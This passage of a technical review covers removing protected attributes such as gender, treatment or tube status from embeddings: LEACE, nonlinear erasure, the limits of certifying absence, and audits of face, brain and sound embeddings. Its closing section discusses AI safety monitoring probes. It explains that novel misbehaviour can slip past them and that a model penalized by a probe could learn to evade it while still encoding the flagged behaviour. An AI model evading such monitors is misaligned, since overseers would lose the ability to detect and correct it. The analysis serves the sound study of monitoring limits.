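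*Task-conditional LEACE*, an alternative from He and colleagues, drops the global requirement. Within each diagnosis, it uses the LEACE formula to remove the differences between patients with and without a tube, which requires removing at most two directions. The hospital needs diagnosis and tube labels to fit the map, but can then apply it to new vectors without either label.

The table gives results in AUROC percent for embeddings from RAD-DINO, a network trained on chest radiographs. The attacker scores for the tube are from the better of a linear and a neural attacker, except in the last row.

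| What the reader predicts | Original | LEACE | Task-conditional LEACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumothorax, linear reader | 90.7 | 73.1 | 86.5 |
| Pneumothorax, neural reader | 91.8 | 89.7 | 90.3 |
| Tube, from the vector alone | 93.4 | 80.4 | 85.7 |
| Tube, within each diagnosis | 87.0 | 77.1 | 76.7 |
| Tube, within each diagnosis, linear attacker | 82.2 | 60.6 | 62.4 |

The LEACE embeddings pass two common checks but still leak tube status. A linear probe for the tube scores exactly 50%, by construction, on the data used to fit the eraser. An attacker with only the embedding scores 80.4%, less than the 88.6% it could score from the diagnosis alone. Within each diagnosis, however, an attacker can still rank patients by tube status with an AUROC of 77.1%. Task-conditional LEACE leaks about as much, but avoids 76% of the performance loss that LEACE causes for linear readers of the task.

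Some of the linear leakage comes from applying an eraser to patients it was not fitted on. When He and colleagues fitted the erasers on the released vectors, a linear attacker scored 56.4% and 53.0% in the two diagnosis groups after LEACE, and 50.2% and 48.3% after the task-conditional version. These results match the theory. In practice, the estimates are weak for patients without a pneumothorax because only 170 of their images show a tube.

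Another defence regresses the embeddings on the protected attribute and subtracts the fitted part, which here included the effect of the diagnosis. After this defence, a neural attacker scored 6.6 to 14.2 points higher within each diagnosis than on the original embeddings, depending on the network.

He and colleagues also tested 85 pairs of attributes from CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs, with four image networks. One attribute in each pair, such as smiling, served as the task and the other as the secret. After LEACE, attackers who knew the task label still averaged between 86.0% and 90.0%, and at least 91% of the original conditional leakage remained. Most of the pairs were only weakly associated, so the new method could save little task accuracy. In the most strongly associated third, it avoided about two thirds of the loss that arises from comparing people with different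 values of the secret attribute. Over all 85 pairs, the improvement did not pass the statistical test the researchers had set in advance.

### Nonlinear erasure

After either version of LEACE, neural networks can still recover most of the information about the attribute. *Nonlinear erasure* tries to prevent this. *Shielded Representations* (2023) extends nullspace projection by training a neural classifier and moving each vector along the classifier's gradient, towards the surface where the classifier gives both values of the attribute equal probability. For a linear classifier, this step is the ordinary projection. The method then trains a new classifier and repeats the process. Unlike nullspace projection, it does not remove dimensions in each round, but a different kind of classifier may still recover the attribute.

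Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham (2026) write in *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* that later methods erase more but still offer limited guarantees. FaRM and KRaM use objectives from rate-distortion theory, the theory of lossy compression. LEOPARD (2025) makes the distribution of vectors similar across groups, and Obliviator (2025) reduces a kernel-based measure of nonlinear dependence.

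Simai and colleagues train an encoder and a decoder together. The encoder turns each vector X into an erased vector Z, and the decoder estimates X from Z and the attribute A. Training minimizes the error in this estimate plus a penalty on the dependence between Z and A. Because the decoder receives A separately, Z doesn't need to contain A for the decoder to reconstruct X.

Their theorem covers the ideal case, in which Z is exactly independent of A and the decoder rebuilds X perfectly. No reader can then learn anything about A from Z. Z also keeps as much information about X as any vector independent of A could. For discrete variables, the proof is short:

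I(X;Z) = H(Z) = H(Z|A) = H(X|A)

The first step holds because X determines Z, and the second because Z and A are independent. The third holds because X and Z determine each other once A is known.

The theorem's erasure result follows directly from assuming independence. Training only reduces an estimate of dependence computed from a finite sample, so the theorem does not guarantee erasure by any particular trained encoder. The theorem also assumes that everything worth keeping is independent of A, which is false for biographies, where profession and gender are associated. In simulations, small violations of this assumption caused only small losses.

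The new method outperformed Obliviator on BERT's biography vectors. It left gender classifiers at about 56% accuracy, close to guessing, and profession classifiers at about 74%. At a similar level of gender accuracy, Obliviator left profession classifiers at 56%, or 61% when it could use profession labels. On LLaMA vectors, the new method left profession accuracy at about 81%, but gender accuracy was still about 63%.

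The decoder can also replace an attribute by rebuilding the vector with another value of A. Simai and colleagues tried this on the last layer of Qwen2.5-7B, changing "toxic" to "non-toxic" as the model generated text. The text's average toxicity score fell from 0.163 to 0.074, but the text strayed slightly more from the prompt's topic. A simpler method, shifting the average vector, lowered the score to 0.095 with a similar loss of relevance to the topic.

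The guarantees differ as follows.

| Method | What it guarantees |
|---|---|
| Nullspace projection | Linear guardedness, if it continues until no linear classifier beats a constant guess on log loss |
| LEACE | Linear guardedness on the data used to fit it |
| Task-conditional LEACE | Linear guardedness within each task label, on the data used to fit it |
| Gradient-based projection, FaRM, KRaM, LEOPARD, Obliviator | No general guarantee of complete erasure |
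| Encoder and decoder of Simai and colleagues | Complete erasure, if independence holds for the whole population |

Even complete erasure would not solve the hospital's problem. He and colleagues prove that when the task and attribute are associated, a vector that is independent of the attribute but keeps any information about the task must have conditional leakage. Conditional leakage can also occur without this association. For example, if the task label and the attribute are separate coin flips and the vector records only whether they agree, the vector alone gives no information about the attribute, but anyone who also knows the task label can work it out.

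Belrose and colleagues conjecture that no practical method can prevent every nonlinear probe from recovering an attribute while preserving the rest of the information in the vector, unless one knows in detail how the data arose. They suspect that erasing an attribute is at least as hard as extracting it, and extraction could be hard because a vector could contain the attribute in encrypted form.

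## Certifying that an attribute is absent

Even if an eraser removes all information about treatment from patients' embeddings, the hospital still has to demonstrate this before releasing them. Without further assumptions, no amount of labelled data can prove that the information is absent, although a single good probe could prove that it is present.

### What a probe's success and failure prove

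Suppose an attribute has two equally common values, and a probe predicts it correctly for 5,600 of 10,000 test vectors that it was not trained on. By Hoeffding's inequality, an average of n independent values between 0 and 1 exceeds its true mean by t or more with probability at most e^(−2nt²). For n = 10,000, this bound is 5% at t = 0.012, so with 95% confidence the probe's true accuracy is at least 54.8%, and the vector carries at least 0.007 bits about the attribute. This conclusion requires no assumption about the shape of the embeddings or the kind of probe. If researchers try 100 probes on the same test set and report the best, they have to divide the 5% among the probes, which widens the margin to only 0.020.

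If the probe gets 5,000 right instead, the same calculation shows that its true accuracy is probably below 51.2%. The calculation doesn't limit how accurate any other probe could be.

Öztürk, Krivokuća Hahn and colleagues (2026) state this asymmetry for face recognition in *TEMPER*. A recognition system stores a vector for each person, called a template, from which an attacker may infer the person's gender. The attacker's log loss gives the usual lower bound on the mutual information between template and gender. An attacker that beats guessing therefore proves leakage, but "an attacker at chance is not evidence of removal".

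Their experiments show that an attacker can fail even when the attribute is still recoverable. They measured balanced accuracy, which averages an attacker's accuracy on women and on men, so guessing scores 50%. Applying LEACE to the templates lowered a linear attacker's score from 65.1% to 48.0%, but a neural attacker scored 95.8% before and 96.0% after.

A neural attacker can also miss an attribute that is still encoded. On one set of altered templates, which all pointed in nearly the same direction, a deep network trained without rescaling its inputs or reweighting errors by class put every face in the more common class. With both changes, a neural attacker scored at least 62.2% on these templates. Öztürk and colleagues therefore report the highest score from four kinds of attacker. They count anything up to 52.5% as close to chance, since the highest of several noisy scores tends to be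 too high.

### Why data alone cannot certify absence

Divide the space of possible embeddings into M tiny cells, each equally likely to contain a vector. If the vectors have a probability density, this is possible for any M. Now compare two ways of producing labels:

- *Independent labels:* every vector gets a fresh coin flip, so the mutual information between vector and label is zero.
- *Cell labels:* someone flips a coin once for each cell before any data arrive, and every vector in that cell gets the result. A reader with the list of cell labels makes no mistakes, so the mutual information is 1 bit.

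A sample of N vectors contains N(N − 1)/2 pairs, and each pair shares a cell with probability 1/M. The probability that at least one pair shares a cell is therefore at most N²/2M. With 10,000 samples and 10 billion cells, this is 0.5%. When no pair shares a cell, every label comes from a different coin, and the data have exactly the same distribution under both schemes.

Suppose a procedure computes an upper bound on the mutual information that is correct at least 95% of the time for every distribution. With cell labels, it must return at least 1 bit at least 95% of the time. Since the two schemes can be distinguished in at most 0.5% of samples, it must also return at least 1 bit at least 94.5% of the time with independent labels, where the true value is zero. Increasing M brings this figure as close to 95% as we like. But 1 bit is an upper bound we could have given without collecting any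 data. A procedure that ignores the data and returns 1 bit with probability 95% and zero otherwise would also satisfy the requirement.

More data do not help. A million samples would contain about 50 pairs that share one of the 10 billion cells, and someone who knew the cells would notice that the labels in every pair agreed. But the bound must also hold for 100 trillion cells, where the chance of a repeat among a million samples is again at most 0.5%. An embedding can be divided into far more cells than that, since splitting each of 768 entries by sign alone gives about 10²³¹.

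The argument also works with biased coins. If the vector carries 0.3 bits about the label, we can bias each cell's coin to match the label frequencies there, and the data will again look the same as if the vector determined the label. A guaranteed upper bound must therefore nearly always be at least about H(A), whatever the true mutual information is. McAllester and Stratos used a similar birthday argument to show that guaranteed lower bounds on mutual information cannot be large.

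When a vector identifies a person, the result is close to labels scattered over cells at random, though perhaps no trained network produces exactly that. Öztürk and colleagues point out that an attacker who holds a labelled template of someone can match a new template to it and look up the gender, so removing gender from templates protects only people the attacker has not seen. The same would be true of an attribute that can't be predicted from anything else, such as which arm of a randomized trial a patient joined. Probes tested on new patients would find nothing, but someone with a list of earlier embeddings and assignments could look up the assignment of any patient on it.

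Öztürk and colleagues also conclude that removing gender from a template, by any method, must reduce recognition accuracy to some extent. A template that determines who someone is also determines every fixed attribute of that person, so it cannot be independent of gender.

### The link to Bayes error

Statisticians met this difficulty long before embeddings, when estimating the *Bayes error* of a classification problem. This is the lowest error rate that any reader can achieve, even with access to the true probabilities p(a|z). An attribute with two equally common values is absent exactly when the Bayes error is 50%. A probe's error on test data gives an upper limit on the Bayes error, but certifying absence requires a lower limit. The Bayes error is zero with cell labels, so the argument above also rules out any useful lower limit that holds for every distribution.

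Training a better classifier does not solve this problem. After 10,000 samples, a new vector falls into an already sampled cell with probability at most one in a million. Any classifier trained on those samples is therefore wrong at least 49.99995% of the time, on average over the possible cell labels, even though the best possible classifier is never wrong.

According to Devroye and Lugosi (1995), if the family of classifiers can fit any labelling of arbitrarily many points, then for every sample size and every learning method there is a distribution on which some classifier is perfect but the learned one has an expected error above a fixed constant. They also cite a result that for any learning method and any sequence of numbers that shrinks to zero, however slowly, there is a distribution on which the method's expected error exceeds the Bayes error by at least the corresponding number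 in the sequence again and again as the sample grows. Antos, Devroye and Györfi (1999), in *Lower Bounds for Bayes Error Estimation*, proved a similar limit for estimates of the Bayes error itself. Some estimators converge to the correct value for every distribution, but without assumptions about the distribution, nobody can say how many samples they need to get close.

Estimating Bayes error takes a lot of data even for well-behaved distributions. *Bayes Error Rate Estimation in Difficult Situations* (Wheat, v. Mohrenschildt and Habibi, 2025) tested estimators on simulated clusters and spheres with known Bayes error. The target was a 95% range less than 5 percentage points wide. The best method, which uses nearest neighbours, needed at least 1,000 samples per class to meet it, and 2,500 with only four features. Other estimators did better than this method as the number of features grew,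 but still missed the target. These ranges also describe only the simulated distributions, so they would not be certificates for a real embedding with 768 entries.

### Certificates from finitely many cells

The impossibility argument relies on the sample almost never having two points in the same cell. It fails if the encoder can output only a few different vectors, each of which occurs many times in the data. *FARE* (Jovanović, Balunović and colleagues, 2023) builds such an encoder from a decision tree, which sorts inputs by a series of simple questions. All inputs that reach the same leaf get the same vector, so k leaves give k vectors, or cells.

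Their certificate limits the *demographic parity distance* of any classifier that someone might train on the vectors. This is the difference between how often the classifier answers "yes" for one group and for the other. A classifier that answers "yes" to 70% of one group and 40% of the other also predicts group membership, with a balanced accuracy of (70% + 60%)/2 = 65%. In general, the distance equals twice this balanced accuracy minus one, so no classifier's distance can exceed

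2 × (balanced accuracy of the best possible reader) − 1

With finitely many cells, the best possible reader is simple. In each cell, it guesses the group for which that cell is more common. Let p(zᵢ) be the share of all inputs in cell i, let qᵢ be the share of that cell's inputs that belong to the first group, and let q be that group's share overall. The reader's balanced accuracy is then

Σ p(zᵢ) × max[ qᵢ/(2q), (1 − qᵢ)/(2(1 − q)) ]

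Jovanović and colleagues bound each part of this sum from data:

- They bound q with a Clopper–Pearson interval, an exact confidence interval for a proportion, using the training data.
- They bound every qᵢ in the same way on validation data that they did not use to build the tree. Each cell gets an equal share of the allowed error probability, so that all the bounds hold together.
- They bound the average over cells with Hoeffding's inequality, using the test data.

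The three error probabilities add up to 5%, so the result holds for this sample with 95% confidence, whatever the input distribution and whatever classifier someone trains later. It does not contradict the impossibility argument, because it restricts the encoder rather than the inputs.

For a fixed number of validation vectors, the certificate weakens as the number of cells grows. Suppose 10,000 validation vectors fall evenly into the cells, and each cell contains equally many members of two equally common groups, so the sample shows no leakage. If we use the whole 5% for the bounds on the individual cells, the certified limit on the distance is about 9 percentage points with 10 cells, 35 with 100 and 92 with 1,000. With one vector per cell, the certificate is practically useless. Rounding an ordinary embedding also leaves finitely many possible vectors, but still far too many for a useful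 certificate.

On a dataset of health records with age as the protected attribute, a classifier trained on one encoder's vectors had an accuracy of 79.3% on its task and a measured distance of 26.2%. The certified limit on this distance was 39.1%, so no classifier can predict the age group from the vector with a balanced accuracy above 69.6%. Jovanović and colleagues then trained 24 other classifiers on the same vectors, including 12 trained to be as unfair as possible. Several were more unfair than the original, but none exceeded the limit.

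Certification reduces accuracy somewhat. The most accurate classifiers on these vectors scored up to 1.5 percentage points below those on the original data, and the loss could be larger when the vectors were reused for new tasks. On one new task, with the measured distance held to at most 20%, accuracy was 74.4%, compared with 78.3% for a method without certificates. Across five new tasks at that setting, the certified limits ranged from 48% to 73%, so a lot of leakage remains possible.

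The certificate also applies only to a reader who has nothing but the vector. As the chest-tube example showed, a reader who also knows the diagnosis may learn more about the attribute. Jovanović and colleagues note that repeating the procedure within each value of the task label would limit this conditional leakage too, though each bound would then be based on fewer samples.

### Certificates from known noise

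Adding noise gives a certificate without any data. Suppose every vector has a length of at most R, and the hospital adds independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to each entry before release. Two original vectors are then at most 2R apart, and a reader who has to say which of them produced a noisy vector is right at most Φ(R/σ) of the time, where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Telling apart two groups of patients cannot be easier than telling apart the two most distinguishable vectors, so for any attribute with two values

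balanced accuracy of any reader ≤ Φ(R/σ)

Tiny cells pose no problem here, because the noise moves vectors from one to another.

Achieving a low limit requires a lot of noise. With σ = R the limit is 84%, and lowering it to 55% takes noise of about 8R in every entry. In a vector of length 1 with 768 entries, a typical entry is about 0.036, so the noise would be some 220 times larger. The same limit applies to every other attribute with two values, including the diagnosis the embedding is meant to convey. The limit also holds for only one release. If the hospital released the same vector 100 times with fresh noise, a reader could average the copies, and the limit would rise from 55% to 90%.

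Weaker noise may leave much of the attribute readable. Tai (2026), in *Pretrained, Frozen, Still Leaking*, calculates the effect for an attribute that occupies its own directions in the vector. If α measures the strength of the attribute there, a linear reader's estimate has a correlation with the true value of

1/√(1 + σ²/α)

Noise as strong as the attribute (σ² = α) leaves a correlation of 0.71, and reducing the correlation to 0.1 requires noise with a standard deviation about ten times √α. Tai also proves that compressing the vector into fewer entries does not by itself certify that the attribute is absent. If the compression preserves the attribute's directions and nothing else interferes with them, a linear reader can recover the attribute completely, however few entries remain.

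Noise can also be added during training. DP-SGD, a widely used training method, limits each example's influence on every update and adds Gaussian noise to the result. Bourne and Allison (2026), in *From Pixels to Privacy-Sensitive Features*, use the known noise level and sampling rate to bound how much information a model's updates can carry about any one training record. They also use a sample of the data to compute, with a stated level of confidence, how unpredictable such records are. Together, the two quantities limit how accurately anyone can reconstruct a record, even an attacker who sees every update and knows all the other records. On four image datasets, the limits remained informative at privacy settings that practitioners consider weak. However, the guarantee covers only records in the training set, so it does not limit what the finished model's embedding of a new patient reveals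 about that patient.

### Smoothness and restricted readers

Another way to rule out scattered labels is to assume that p(a|z) changes only gradually with z. Neighbouring vectors then have similar label frequencies, so a sample can bound the frequencies throughout a cell of moderate size. But as with nearest-neighbour estimators, the number of samples needed grows exponentially with dimension. With ten cells per dimension, an intrinsic dimension of 12 means a trillion cells, and each needs enough samples for a useful bound.

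The data cannot confirm the assumption either, because cell labels violate it and still look like independent coin flips. Jovanović and colleagues make a similar objection to earlier fairness certificates that relied on smooth densities or on data from a mixture of Gaussians. Such a certificate may fail on an organisation's actual data.

A certificate can avoid assumptions about the data by covering only a restricted class of models that read the vectors. The PAC bound on V-information and the linear guardedness that LEACE provides are guarantees of this kind. LEACE's guarantee covers only linear models, so it did not apply to the neural attacker that scored 96.0% on face templates after LEACE. A restricted certificate is useful when an organisation controls how people will read the vectors, as a company might inside its own software, but the organisation loses that control once it publishes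 them.

| Assumption | Readers covered | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Few possible vectors | All readers of the vector | Less detail for other tasks, and many samples per cell |
| Known noise | All readers of a single release | The task becomes as hard to read as the attribute |
| Smooth label probabilities | All readers, if the assumption is true | Samples grow exponentially with intrinsic dimension |
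| Restricted reader | Only the chosen family | No protection against anyone else |

### Guarantees that assume a perfect adversary

Many privacy methods train an encoder against an *adversary*, a classifier trained to predict the protected attribute A from the representation Z. The theory behind these methods often assumes that the adversary is always optimal, so that its loss equals H(A|Z). An encoder that raised this loss to H(A) would then reduce the mutual information between A and Z to zero. But the encoder can also raise a real adversary's loss by encoding the attribute in a form that the adversary does not detect.

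In *RESFL*, Wasif, Moore and Cho (2025) conclude that their training method "provably suppresses sensitive attribute information" in object detectors trained across many devices. They derive the encoder's privacy loss using the best adversary for each encoder, but train by alternating between updating the adversary and updating the encoder. These updates do not ensure that the adversary is ever optimal, so the proof does not apply to the trained encoder. They do state that they offer no formal differential privacy guarantee.

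Öztürk and colleagues measured how large the gap can be. They trained a variant of their method at four strengths of privacy penalty. The adversary used in training ended with a balanced accuracy of at most 51.8%, but a new neural attacker trained afterwards on the finished templates scored at least 62.2% on every version. They acknowledge that their theory also requires an optimal classifier, and they base every claim about leakage on attackers trained after the method was fixed. This is good practice, but such attackers still give only lower bounds on leakage.

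### Audits of brain, face and sound embeddings

Without a certificate, an organisation can still look for leakage before it releases embeddings. Recent audits found it in three kinds of data.

Tai examined embeddings of brain recordings (EEG) from three pretrained networks, BIOT, LaBraM and EEGPT. The attributes described how a recording's power was spread over frequencies. Tai trained a linear decoder on one network's embeddings, then fitted a linear map from another network's embeddings into the first network's embedding space. For people who were in neither training set, the decoded attributes correlated better with the true ones than attributes decoded from random or shuffled embeddings did. The lower end of the 95% interval for this advantage was at least 0.081 in all six pairings. That is a small correlation, but it is enough to prove that the attributes are present. It also shows that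 an attacker can train the decoder on a different network from the one that produced the released embeddings.

Tai also tested, on the same material, whether an attacker could tell which recordings had trained a classifier built on the embeddings. The results were less alarming, with AUROC ranging from 50% to 70%, and an organisation that ran only this test might have approved the release. Training the classifier with DP-SGD left the frequency attributes as readable as before, because the noise affects the classifier and not the frozen embeddings.

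For face templates, Öztürk and colleagues compared their method with ten earlier ones. Nullspace projection never brought the best attacker's accuracy on gender below 92%. Over most of their range, four other methods did worse than keeping the leading principal components or a random selection of entries, neither of which uses gender labels. Their own method reduced the best attacker's accuracy to 52.5% or less while the system still recognised 82.4% of matching pairs at a low rate of false matches, compared with 76.7% for the best earlier method. Additional attackers, some trained on data closer to the test set, changed the leakage by up to 3.5 points for settings of this kind, so a reported 52.5% could be 56%.

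*What Do Sound Event Embeddings Reveal?* (Chhaglani, 2027) tested four networks that devices use to recognise sounds such as alarms and coughs. A linear probe trained on one two-second clip from each of five speakers identified the speaker of new clips 43% of the time from YAMNet's embeddings and 72% from CLAP's, compared with 20% by chance. Probes for the speaker's gender scored between 73% and 100%, compared with 50% by chance.

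The gender scores are hard to interpret because the dataset has only 100 clips and the same speakers may appear in both training and testing, as Chhaglani acknowledges. A probe that recognises the five voices can memorise which ones are female. It might do as well on two arbitrary groups of speakers, and a control task using such groups would show how much of the score comes from recognising individuals. The audit is therefore good evidence that the embeddings identify speakers, but weaker evidence that they reveal the gender of speakers the probe was not trained on.

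### When a monitoring probe raises no alarm

AI companies use probes to watch for dangerous requests and behaviour. *AI safety at the frontier paper highlights of January 2026* describes systems from Anthropic and Google DeepMind in which a cheap probe screens traffic and sends some of it to a language model for examination. Google DeepMind's probes did at least as well as Gemini 2.5 Flash at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost. Sending 8% of the traffic to that model produced fewer errors than using it for everything. The language model can correct the probe's false alarms but not its misses, because it never receives the traffic that the probe lets through.

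The absence of an alarm from a probe is evidence that a model is behaving well only to the extent that the probe can detect the misbehaviour in question. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a model is misbehaving, and that a probe catches 90% of the misbehaviour in its tests and raises a false alarm 1% of the time. If it raises no alarm, the chance of misbehaviour falls to 1.1%. If there is also a 50% chance that any misbehaviour would be of a new kind, which triggers the probe no more often than harmless behaviour does, the chance falls only to 5.8%. Test data cannot be used to estimate the probability of a new kind of misbehaviour, and monitoring probes are usually used without any of the assumptions needed to certify that misbehaviour is absent.

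If a company penalizes a model whenever a probe flags it, the model could learn to evade that probe while still encoding what the probe was meant to detect. In the experiment on face templates, the adversary used in training scored 51.8%, but a new attacker could still read the attribute. That experiment used face embeddings, so it doesn't show how often this would happen in language models.

Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind, who builds these tools, argues in *Interpretability will not reliably find deceptive AI* against relying on a model's internals for highly reliable safeguards. Henry (2026), in *Whatever the Odds*, quotes his view that such methods may demonstrate misalignment, "but failure to do so tells us little".

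Lindsey (2026) reported in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic's newer models can solve more problems without writing out their reasoning, which makes it more urgent to develop and evaluate monitors that read the models' internal activity. Anthropic already runs monitors based on tools that translate this activity into text, but Lindsey does not consider the tools reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. The UK's AI Security Institute takes a similar view of monitoring in general. Its *Technical primer* (2026) describes many of the techniques as new and their efficacy and limits as "poorly understood".
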